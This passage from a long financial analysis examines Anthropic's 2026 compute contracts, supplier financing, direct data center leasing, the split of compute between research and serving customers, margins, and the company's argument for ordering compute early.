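Neither sum is reliable. Global Data Center Hub warned that the figures in the filing overlap and that readers cannot simply add them. For example, if Anthropic had a $100 billion contract in June and raised it to $110 billion in September, the $245 billion may include the full $110 billion. Adding the June figure would then count $100 billion twice. Leases that Anthropic signed in the first half of 2026 could also appear in both the $417 billion and the $321.4 billion.

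Gizmodo's number was nevertheless close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic gave a week later. Anthropic's total also covered commitments beyond the seven suppliers and the later TPUs, so the similarity does not show that Gizmodo added up the right items.

None of these totals is the amount that Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Zinner made this point about adding up all the commitments, because some figures are minimums, some cover agreements that either side can cancel, and some depend on deliveries years away. For the cloud contracts alone, the closest figure to a firm amount is the $269.4 billion in minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus the payments to SpaceX up to its earliest exit dates.

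### Four kinds of chips

Anthropic can divide its orders among so many suppliers because Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Supporting all of them takes a good deal of engineering, because the chips differ in how they store and move data and in their programming tools. A model that runs well on one type may run slowly on another, or not at all, until engineers rewrite parts of its code.

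Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work goes to which chips across the different clouds. According to Forlini, the company says this took "years of significant investment to build". When Anthropic announced the Google and Broadcom deal in April, it said that using several types of chip lets it match each task to the chips that suit it best and leaves its customers less exposed if one platform has trouble.

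Anthropic can send a customer's question wherever there is room, because answering it takes only a small group of chips for a short time. A large training run is harder to move because it may need many thousands of identical chips with fast connections between them, and switching to another type of chip halfway through would be slow and expensive.

This flexibility should help Anthropic most when it is negotiating, before it signs a contract. Google, Amazon and the sellers of Nvidia capacity all know that Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere. A company tied to one chip could not credibly make that threat. The flexibility also makes the exit from SpaceX more useful, because Anthropic can replace Nvidia chips with Trainium or TPUs if it has enough of them.

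Being able to move work between cloud providers helps much less with contracts that Anthropic has already signed. Suppose it moves $1 billion of work from Google to Amazon because Amazon has become cheaper. If that takes its spending with Google below the minimum, it still owes Google the $1 billion. Anthropic can still choose the best chip for a task, but doing so saves little money until it has used up its minimums.

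The shortage of compute further weakens Anthropic's bargaining position. Anthropic stated in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it had available. Suppliers know that a buyer that needs all the capacity it can get has little reason to turn down an offer. The Nscale price of about $16.3 million per megawatt a year is a small piece of evidence for this, since it shows no sign of a discount on the going rate.

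Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers also develop competing models and resell Claude. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. According to The Culled Criterion, cloud marketplaces handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a dispute over compute could also hurt sales.

Amazon and Google have linked their financing to compute. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a capacity milestone under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Google has offered up to $20 billion through December 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. Anthropic had not drawn any of Google's money by 30 June. If Anthropic moved its growth away from Amazon, it might have to wait longer for the next $5 billion,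 a delay that price comparisons between chips do not include.

Analysts disagree about which chipmaker benefits most. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in May that the SpaceX deal reinforced Nvidia's dominance, because Anthropic's largest new capacity agreement used Nvidia chips despite the company's close ties to Amazon and Google. The SpaceX deal was the largest only in immediately available capacity. Amazon had promised far more two weeks earlier, though most of it would arrive later.

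If the Google contract is entirely for TPUs, the Amazon contract for Trainium and the Microsoft contract for Nvidia chips, then about 43% of the $637 billion is for TPUs, 39% for Nvidia chips and 17% for Trainium. Nvidia's share of the capacity is probably lower than 39%, since its chips appear to cost more per megawatt.

Adding AMD and the deliveries for 2028 to 2031 raises the TPU share to just over half. Broadcom and others would supply many of those chips, but Google designs every TPU, and its Gemini models compete with Claude. Although Anthropic has spread its contracts over at least eight companies, it has become more dependent on a chip controlled by one of its main rivals.

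## 26 October 2026: leasing its own data centers and chips

Anthropic plans to get only part of its compute from cloud companies. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and puts them in data centers that other companies build and run for it. Forlini reported that the company told investors Direct should "represent a growing share" of its compute investments and bring "long-term economic advantages".

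Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and as of 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Developers and lenders pay for the construction and most of the hardware. They can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

### From an empty site to a running data center

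Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of five US sites that Anthropic will use through Fluidstack, its partner since November 2025. At each site, a developer first provides the land, a grid connection and the permits. A separate project company then borrows from large investors to build the data center, which it owns. The five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of capacity.

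The project company leases the finished building to Fluidstack, which operates it and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Fluidstack starts paying rent as the developer hands over each part, and that rent repays the lenders. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund completing the buildings. Fluidstack's lease there runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

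AI XPV Platform, a separate company set up to own the chips, has arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the hardware they could seize if Anthropic stopped paying.

Anthropic described its strategy as securing "data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it opens. Anthropic also told investors that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past, so it has some reason to secure space before deciding exactly which chips to install.

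In newer deals, Anthropic does not lease through Fluidstack. It leases TeraWulf's Kentucky site directly for 20 years, with delivery from late 2027. In August it announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. Their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, Macquarie (2026) said. Anthropic will pay rent but will not own, build or fund these sites, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*.

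Power is a partial exception. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract for a company that rents out data center space. It also signed a $3.4 billion deal for generating equipment, according to Hong (2026), *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*.

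### Two rent figures for the same chips

Forlini put the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The September draft of the prospectus also listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases through Broadcom. The two figures overlap, so their sum of $286 billion would count some commitments twice. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on that draft, describes the $125.2 billion as a five-year lease of TPU capacity, which the Broadcom leases also cover.

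Interest probably explains the $36 billion difference. If Anthropic pays $161.2 billion in equal quarterly amounts over five years, an interest rate of about 10% would make those payments worth $125.2 billion at the start. That rate is plausible, since Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% on a related loan.

The smaller figure, $125.2 billion, also looks like a hardware price. It comes to about $36 million per megawatt when divided by the 3.5 GW that Broadcom disclosed in April. AI XPV is borrowing almost the same amount, up to $34.5 million per megawatt, for similar systems. The larger figure might instead include a second chip lease, such as AI XPV's, but it would still include the $125.2 billion.

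Neither figure seems to include rent for buildings, although Forlini presents the $125.2 billion as the rent for Anthropic's own data centers. If the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started on 30 June includes the full $161.2 billion, about $160 billion is left for buildings, power and other equipment.

### Direct leasing compared with the cloud

22V Research (2026) expects direct leasing to raise Anthropic's profit margins, because a powered shell costs about $2 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $16 million for finished Nvidia capacity. Parameter also says the motive is cost, since Anthropic would no longer pay a cloud company's markup.

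The saving is much smaller once the chips are included. If the $161.2 billion covers 3.5 GW for five years, the chips cost about $9.2 million per megawatt a year. Adding the shell brings the total to about $11.2 million, 30% less than the cloud price. Electricity and operating costs would reduce the saving further. The comparison is also between different chips, and a megawatt of Nvidia's newest systems may do a different amount of work than a megawatt of TPUs.

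Anthropic gains some control by leasing directly. It can have a site built to its needs, and no cloud company can give the space to its own AI teams instead. But Anthropic also depends more on Broadcom. 22V Research expects Broadcom's chips to make up over 70% of Anthropic's capacity by the end of the decade. Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies and finances the hardware.

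The obligations can also last much longer. Anthropic's main cloud contracts run for about seven to ten years and its Broadcom leases for five, but some power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year. A data center agreement of that length would outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that a lender can fall back on the chips if a chip lease fails, while a gas plant built for Anthropic depends on Anthropic paying for two decades.

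If construction is late, the developer and its lenders bear much of the direct cost. Parekh reported that the developer Cipher agreed to absorb the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site for Fluidstack. But Anthropic still loses the use of the capacity during the delay. Parekh also relayed an estimate that opening new capacity early is worth $1.3 billion a month, which suggests that delays are expensive too. Since the building and the chips have separate leases, Anthropic may also have to pay for one while it waits for the other. In a cloud contract, the supplier is responsible for coordinating the two.

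If a leased data center sits empty, Anthropic bears most of the loss. Its large cloud contracts also have minimum payments, but those end in 2033 or 2036. If demand for Claude fell in the 2030s, Anthropic could still owe rent on its 20-year leases long after its minimum payments to Google and Amazon had ended.

### Which supplier is lending, investing or guaranteeing

Broadcom, Google and Amazon have together offered Anthropic up to $77 billion. The table compares each offer with what Anthropic had committed to pay that supplier, using the public filing for Google and Amazon and the September draft for Broadcom.

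| Supplier | Offer | Form | Direction of the money | Share of Anthropic's commitment to that supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Loan that can convert into shares | No cash to Anthropic; Broadcom accepts notes instead of rent | 26% |
| Google | Up to $20 billion | Investment, probably in shares | Google to Anthropic | 17% |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Convertible loan before the listing, shares after it | Amazon to Anthropic | 14% |

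The Broadcom loan covers only the quarterly rent on its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, quotes the contract as ruling out any payment in cash. When rent falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. The notes accrue 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest.

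In April Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. KSL reported that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that Anthropic draws Amazon's money by issuing convertible notes or, after a listing, common stock. Anthropic went public in November, so new draws should now be in common stock. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, in about May 2029. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future share sales. The $15 billion and this option add up to the "up to $20 billion more" in Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), so Axios was probably describing the same money.

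The form of Google's offer is less certain. Google is offering funding, not a guarantee, and its existing stake is in non-voting shares, so an investment in shares seems likely. Alphabet, Google's parent, also gives the amount as $20 billion in its accounts. But Rijo says $30 billion is tied to revenue targets, and Saanya Ojha's *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun* puts Alphabet's whole investment at up to $40 billion. All three figures would be correct if Google had already provided half of the $40 billion, including $10 billion of the part tied to targets.

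Guarantees are separate from the $77 billion. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of AI XPV's debt, and would pay only if Anthropic defaults and selling the chips does not raise enough to cover the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Epoch AI cautions that the guarantee explains only part of this difference, because the lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last.

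Google provides similar support for Fluidstack's rent. At Lake Mariner, it can either pay missed rent and take over the lease or pay off part of the debt. In return, it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. In June, *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* relayed reports that Google might also guarantee leases Anthropic planned to hold itself, under more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 GW. Google or Broadcom pays nothing under a guarantee unless someone defaults, and any payment goes to the landlord or lenders, not to Anthropic.

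### One dollar through the circle

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. They also own part of the company and use its models. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these companies may "gain insight" into its business that could inform their own strategies. They have little formal power as shareholders. Anthropic noted on the S-1's cover that "strategic business partners" hold most of its Class N shares, which carry no votes, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google.

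Suppose Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic in return for $1 worth of shares, and Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon keeps the shares and gets its dollar back, minus the cost of running the chips. It reports the dollar as cloud revenue, so its cloud business has grown even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

Anthropic had about $2.08 of sales for every $1 it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, by Parekh's figures, though another dollar spent on chips would not necessarily bring in as much.

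If customers bought that full $2.08 through Amazon's cloud, Amazon would also earn a sales fee. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting by 龙玥 (Long Yue), puts the average fee paid to Amazon and Google in 2025 at about 16 cents per dollar. At that rate, Amazon would keep 33 cents and Anthropic would receive $1.75. The $2.08 comes from outside the circle unless the customer is Amazon itself.

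### Do outside customers pay for the compute?

Critics worry that suppliers are financing their own sales, which would make demand for AI look stronger than it is. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) argues that circular deals hide the true finances of AI companies, and that Anthropic's compute contracts are effectively debts, though they do not appear on its balance sheet.

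Ojha replied that Anthropic limits how much customers can use Claude because demand exceeds what the company can supply, and said usage had grown 80-fold in a year. Revenue, a firmer measure, grew about 13-fold between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Patience reported a survey that supports the claim of a shortage, in which 62% of companies using Claude had seen work slowed or blocked by usage limits or capacity caps in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

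The accounts support the critics for 2025 and Ojha for 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and had revenue of $4.6 billion, so investors, including Amazon and Google, covered the gap. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was almost twice its compute expense, and its operations brought in cash. It had raised $141.1 billion in its history and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it raised.

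This argument would fail if the suppliers were also the main customers. Anthropic has not published how much each supplier buys, but two customers accounted for about a fifth of first-half revenue. Even if both were cloud suppliers, the third could not have bought more than the smaller of the two, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would make up about 30% at most. Microsoft has also cut its spending on Claude, which is hard to explain if its purchases were meant to prop up Anthropic.

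The share of sales made through Amazon's and Google's clouds is much higher. It rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Long describes these as sales made through the platforms, so the figure measures Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google as sales channels more than demand from the two companies themselves. Anthropic counts the full customer price as revenue, including the part the platform keeps, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. At the 2025 fee rate, the platforms' part would be about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 8% of revenue. Without it, revenue would still be well above compute expense.

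Anthropic has committed $386 billion to Broadcom, Google and Amazon, much more than it has spent in the past. Those three companies could finance at most about 20% of that amount, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

The suppliers' own results are more exposed to this circular financing than Anthropic's revenue is. Anthropic and OpenAI account for roughly half of the $2 trillion in unfilled orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report relayed by The Decoder. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Part of that value is a matter of judgment. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes on the same day differed by $15.7 billion.

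If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon could lose orders and much of the value of its Anthropic shares. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. In a default, Broadcom could lose that business, be left with up to $42 billion of unpaid notes plus interest, and have to pay AI XPV's lenders as well.

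## What past compute was used for: research or serving customers

Revenue from customers can pay for Anthropic's future compute only if serving them costs much less than they pay. In the first half of 2026, running Claude for customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, while compute for developing new models cost about 40 cents. Anthropic reports both in a single expense line, which has grown greatly since 2023.

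### Compute expense from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic recorded compute and infrastructure expenses of $433 million in 2023 and $7.3 billion in 2025. EconoTimes reported that these expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The third quarter alone exceeded that first-half total, at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

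The half-year totals can be split into quarters using two ratios from Parekh. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Revenue was $376 million, so compute cost about $944 million, which leaves $1.39 billion of the half-year total for the second quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. Revenue was $11.6 billion, so compute cost about $5.55 billion, which leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. The table gives revenue and expense in billions of dollars.

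| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (full year) | 0.04 | 0.43 | $0.09 |
| First quarter 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Second half 2025 | 3.4 | 5.0 | $0.69 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | 3.40 | $1.39 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | $1.71 |

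Parekh also reports that compute costs grew 300% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, to four times their earlier level. Four times $1.39 billion is $5.56 billion, so the quarterly estimates are consistent.

### The research share

The research share has to come from a subtraction:

research share = (total compute expense − serving compute − other uses) ÷ total compute expense

In Fortune, Kahn put the cost of serving tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is 27% of the total compute bill of $8.945 billion, which is consistent with Downing's estimate that less than a third went on serving customers. If the rest all went on research, the research share was 73%.

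Kahn's other figure, $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure cost of research and development, cannot be right as described, because Anthropic spent only $8.945 billion on compute for all purposes. Adding the $2.4 billion for customers would bring the total to $12.1 billion, 35% more than Anthropic spent.

The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay. US accounting rules require companies to disclose that total even if their income statement has no line for it. The amount is also plausible. If research compute was about $6.5 billion, other research costs were about $3.2 billion. Anthropic's whole personnel expense was $3.15 billion, including sales and administrative staff, so some of the $3.2 billion would have gone to something other than pay, perhaps training data.

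The 73% figure is an upper estimate because some compute may have served neither research nor paying customers. Claude has free users, and a company can reasonably treat the cost of answering them as marketing. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work unrelated to research. If such uses cost $500 million in the first half, the research share would fall to 68%.

Splitting the third quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill between research and serving customers requires an assumption about serving costs. If serving costs stayed at 15% of revenue, they came to $2.5 billion, and research accounted for at most 75% of the bill. If they rose to 20% of revenue, research accounted for at most 66%. Serving costs would have had to reach 29% of revenue, about twice their first-half level, to make up half the bill. Research therefore probably still used most of the compute, though its exact share is uncertain.

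The research share was lower in 2025. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they were about $1.0 billion, or 44% of compute expense, in the earlier period. Before the filing, Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Those amounts give a research share of 60%, between the shares for the two half-years, though their total is about $500 million less than Anthropic later disclosed.

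| Period | Serving compute | Research compute, at most | Research share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2025 | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion | 56% |
| 2025, estimated before the filing | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% |
| First half 2026 | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 73% |
| Third quarter 2026, if serving cost 15% of revenue | $2.5 billion | $7.4 billion | 75% |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Spending on serving compute fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. More efficient models and chips could explain part of this drop, and so could keeping the chips busier.

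Anthropic may also record some of the cost of serving customers outside its compute line. Almost half of its sales go through cloud marketplaces. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) raises the question of whether estimates of a developer's chip use should include models that run on a cloud partner's own platform, since the partner shares the revenue. If Amazon paid for the chips behind some Claude sales and recovered the cost from its fee, Anthropic would record that cost as a partnership expense. The true cost of serving customers would then be higher than $2.4 billion.

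### What research compute buys

Developing a model involves several kinds of work that need large numbers of chips:

- **Experiments.** Researchers train many smaller models to test changes in design, training data or method. They then repeat the promising tests at a larger scale, since an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one.
- **Synthetic data.** An existing model writes text, problems or worked solutions, from which a newer model learns.
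- **Final training runs.** Engineers train the model that the company intends to release, first on a very large collection of text and other data.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Companies use this both in experiments and in the later stages of a final run.
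- **Testing.** Staff measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, often by running it on thousands of tasks.

Much of the computation used for research is the same physical work as serving customers. In reinforcement learning, for example, a large part of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. The accounts classify computation by its purpose, so the same chips can count toward serving customers when they run customers' queries during the day and toward research when they produce training data at night.

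Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs were a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on compute as the other two. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments to its position at the frontier, where a company has many plausible directions to explore and must find out which ideas work at scale.

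A dollar may also buy less computation when spent on experiments than on a final training run. Engineers prepare a final run carefully to keep thousands of chips busy, while chips used for experiments sit idle more often. A company's research spending can therefore look very large compared with the computation used to train its released models.

The main historical comparison is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to inference, a figure relayed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and most of the rest to research. Patel thought the inference share had since risen to about half or more. Anthropic's inference share instead fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% a year later, even though its sales were growing much faster than its compute bill.

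How much faster research goes with more compute is harder to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling both labor and compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling compute alone raises it by only 37%, because researchers still have to think of ideas worth testing. Anthropic's research compute expense grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If the price of compute stayed the same, the added compute alone would have roughly doubled the rate of progress under the model.

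Tadepalli applies the model to a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Once Tadepalli includes the growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are assumed, but Tadepalli argues that the main result does not depend on this particular equation.

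### Safety research

Anthropic presents safety research as central to its purpose, but the expense lines in the S-1 group costs by what the company bought, so they do not separate safety research from other research.

In a separate report of 17 September, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12%.

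If that week was typical and research compute cost about $7.4 billion in the third quarter, safety work used roughly $450 million of compute in those three months. But one week may not represent a quarter, and the July estimate may define research compute differently from the accounts. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities, for instance, is both a safety measure and a normal step before release.

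The share of compute is also a poor measure of total safety effort, because some safety research needs many people and few chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three ways for the public to follow AI development inside companies. It discusses reserving compute for safety work and limiting how much AI research agents can use. It also describes a plan to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

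### Revenue per compute dollar

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute expense rose from 40 cents at the start of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, passing one dollar around the end of 2025. It fell to $1.71 in the third quarter of 2026 because compute expense rose by about 78% while revenue rose by 47%.

Lower prices explain only a little of the fall. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. The ratio would have been $1.77 if the company had earned that revenue on the same usage. Most of the fall came from the compute bill, which included $5.0 billion for short-term capacity at higher prices.

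The ratio is the product of two others:

revenue per compute dollar = revenue per serving dollar × serving share of compute

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Serving made up 44% of compute spending, so Anthropic earned 50 cents per dollar of total compute spending. A year later, it earned $6.79 per dollar spent on serving, which made up 27% of the total, so it earned $1.82 per dollar overall. If serving's share had stayed at 44%, the overall figure would have been nearly $3. The whole improvement therefore came from serving customers more profitably, and the growing share spent on research made it smaller.

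A company can therefore raise its revenue per compute dollar quickly by doing less research, even if that damages its future sales. The ratio can also fall harmlessly, for example when new research capacity arrives months before the models it helps develop. Investors who compare the ratio across quarters also need to know research's share of compute, which they have to estimate for the third quarter.

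### The margin with and without research

Subtracting only the $2.4 billion cost of serving compute from first-half revenue leaves $13.9 billion, or 85% of revenue. Software companies have similar margins because serving another customer costs them little. Subtracting all compute costs leaves $7.3 billion, or 45%. Both calculations exclude staff, marketing and the fees that cloud platforms keep. At the 2025 rate, those fees would lower each margin by about eight percentage points.

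Whether research compute counts against gross margin matters for Anthropic's valuation. Before the filing, the data company PitchBook (2026) judged that a valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50%, along with revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. It put the second-quarter margin at about 44%, which is what remains if compute takes 56% of revenue, so it was probably counting all compute, including research. Compute's share was actually 48%, which gives a margin of 52% by the same method. The third-quarter margin is 42%, near the bottom of PitchBook's range. With research compute excluded, Anthropic would have easily met PitchBook's margin requirement in the first half.

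SiliconANGLE (2026) argued in April that companies such as Anthropic should include training in their cost of goods sold. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting profitability including and excluding training costs. The companies look like software businesses when those costs are excluded, but like some of the most capital-intensive businesses anywhere when they are included.

The dispute is only about the gross margin. Moving research compute from one category to another would not change the operating loss, which already includes all compute costs.

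The case for treating research as a running cost depends on how quickly models become outdated. A drug company can stop research and still sell a successful patented drug for years, but Patel argues that AI companies expect their current models to look very poor within a year. Most of Anthropic's customers can switch if a competitor releases a better model. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research. A company in that position could look very profitable by stopping research for a few months, but it would probably start losing customers soon afterwards.

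The opposing argument is that research pays off later, so subtracting this year's research from this year's revenue understates a growing company's profitability. Anthropic spent between $4.1 billion and $4.6 billion on research compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it had $5.9 billion of revenue left after paying for serving compute and everything else except research compute. If models from the 2025 research brought in most of that period's revenue, they earned back the cost of their research compute within six months. Anthropic made an operating loss because it spent about $6.5 billion on research compute for the next models.

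Both arguments can be right about different parts of the research. Some of it keeps Anthropic level with competitors, and some is a bet on much larger sales. If *k* is the share that Anthropic needs just to keep its customers, then

margin = 1 − (serving compute + *k* × research compute) ÷ revenue

This gives 85% for the first half of 2026 if *k* is zero, 65% if it is one half and 45% if it is one. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure *k*, and the company may not know it either, because *k* depends on how much competitors spend. Several well-funded companies are releasing new models every few months, so a value near zero is hard to defend.

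The margin after all compute is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay for its contracts. Because of the take-or-pay minimums, cutting research would save Anthropic little on capacity it has already promised to buy, unless it could sell that capacity to customers. It probably could have sold much of it in 2026, when customers wanted more than it could supply. In a slump it could not, and cutting research would then save much less than the 85% margin suggests.

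### Growth compared with OpenAI

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You's analysis for Epoch AI. For Anthropic, Epoch AI compares total spending in 2023 with the annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026. Spending rose 91-fold over the roughly 3.1 years between the midpoints of those periods, or about 4.2-fold a year.

This rate does not depend on the unusually high costs of the third quarter of 2026. Using the first half of 2026 as the end point instead gives 3.9-fold a year.

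OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, from a larger base. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's $7.3 billion. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be nearly $29 billion, 57% of what OpenAI plans to spend.

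These rates measure money, and the number of chips may grow more slowly. Patel noted that spot prices for compute, which buyers pay for capacity at short notice, had risen more than 40% from a low in February. Some of Anthropic's extra spending therefore bought the same capacity at a higher price. Still, both companies have probably been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, because the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

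Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute in the 12 months to 30 September 2026. Payments due in the following 12 months total $70.7 billion, a little over three times as much, so growth should stay rapid for another year. Fourfold annual growth could hardly last much longer, though, because two more years of it would raise annual spending from $40 billion to $640 billion, more than two-thirds of everything Anthropic has committed to spend through 2045.

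## Why Anthropic said its investments may seem "irresponsibly large"

Anthropic seems to have expected its spending to alarm some investors. On the day the S-1 came out, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quoted the company's description of investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". "At first glance" implies that the sums look more reasonable to someone who accepts Anthropic's view of where AI is heading. The description refers to investments in general, but Rijo reported that Anthropic described "substantially all" of the $895.4 billion in commitments it listed on 2 November as related to compute and infrastructure.

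The company also expects a very large market. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure is the most that customers might spend on products like Anthropic's, not a forecast of its own sales. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are 3% of that market, but 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

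### The argument in four steps

Anthropic's reasons for ordering so much compute so early come from several parts of the filing. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Better models take more compute. Anthropic wrote that its ability to develop and run frontier models, the most capable ones, depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reported.
2. Better models bring in more revenue. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks to humanity*.
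3. Anthropic has to order compute years before it needs it. Suppliers must first build the capacity, and what they can offer at short notice costs much more.
4. A company that runs short of compute falls behind. Anthropic competes for capacity with some of the world's richest technology companies, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research.

A cloud company could give similar reasons for building early. Anthropic's argument is unusual because it relies on AI doing AI research, which could make it very hard for a company that falls behind to catch up.

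### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), Claude already does part of the work of developing its successors, including coding, running experiments, making training data and testing models for safety, and Anthropic counts this among its biggest structural advantages. Mowshowitz calls closing the loop the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims in the S-1 that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

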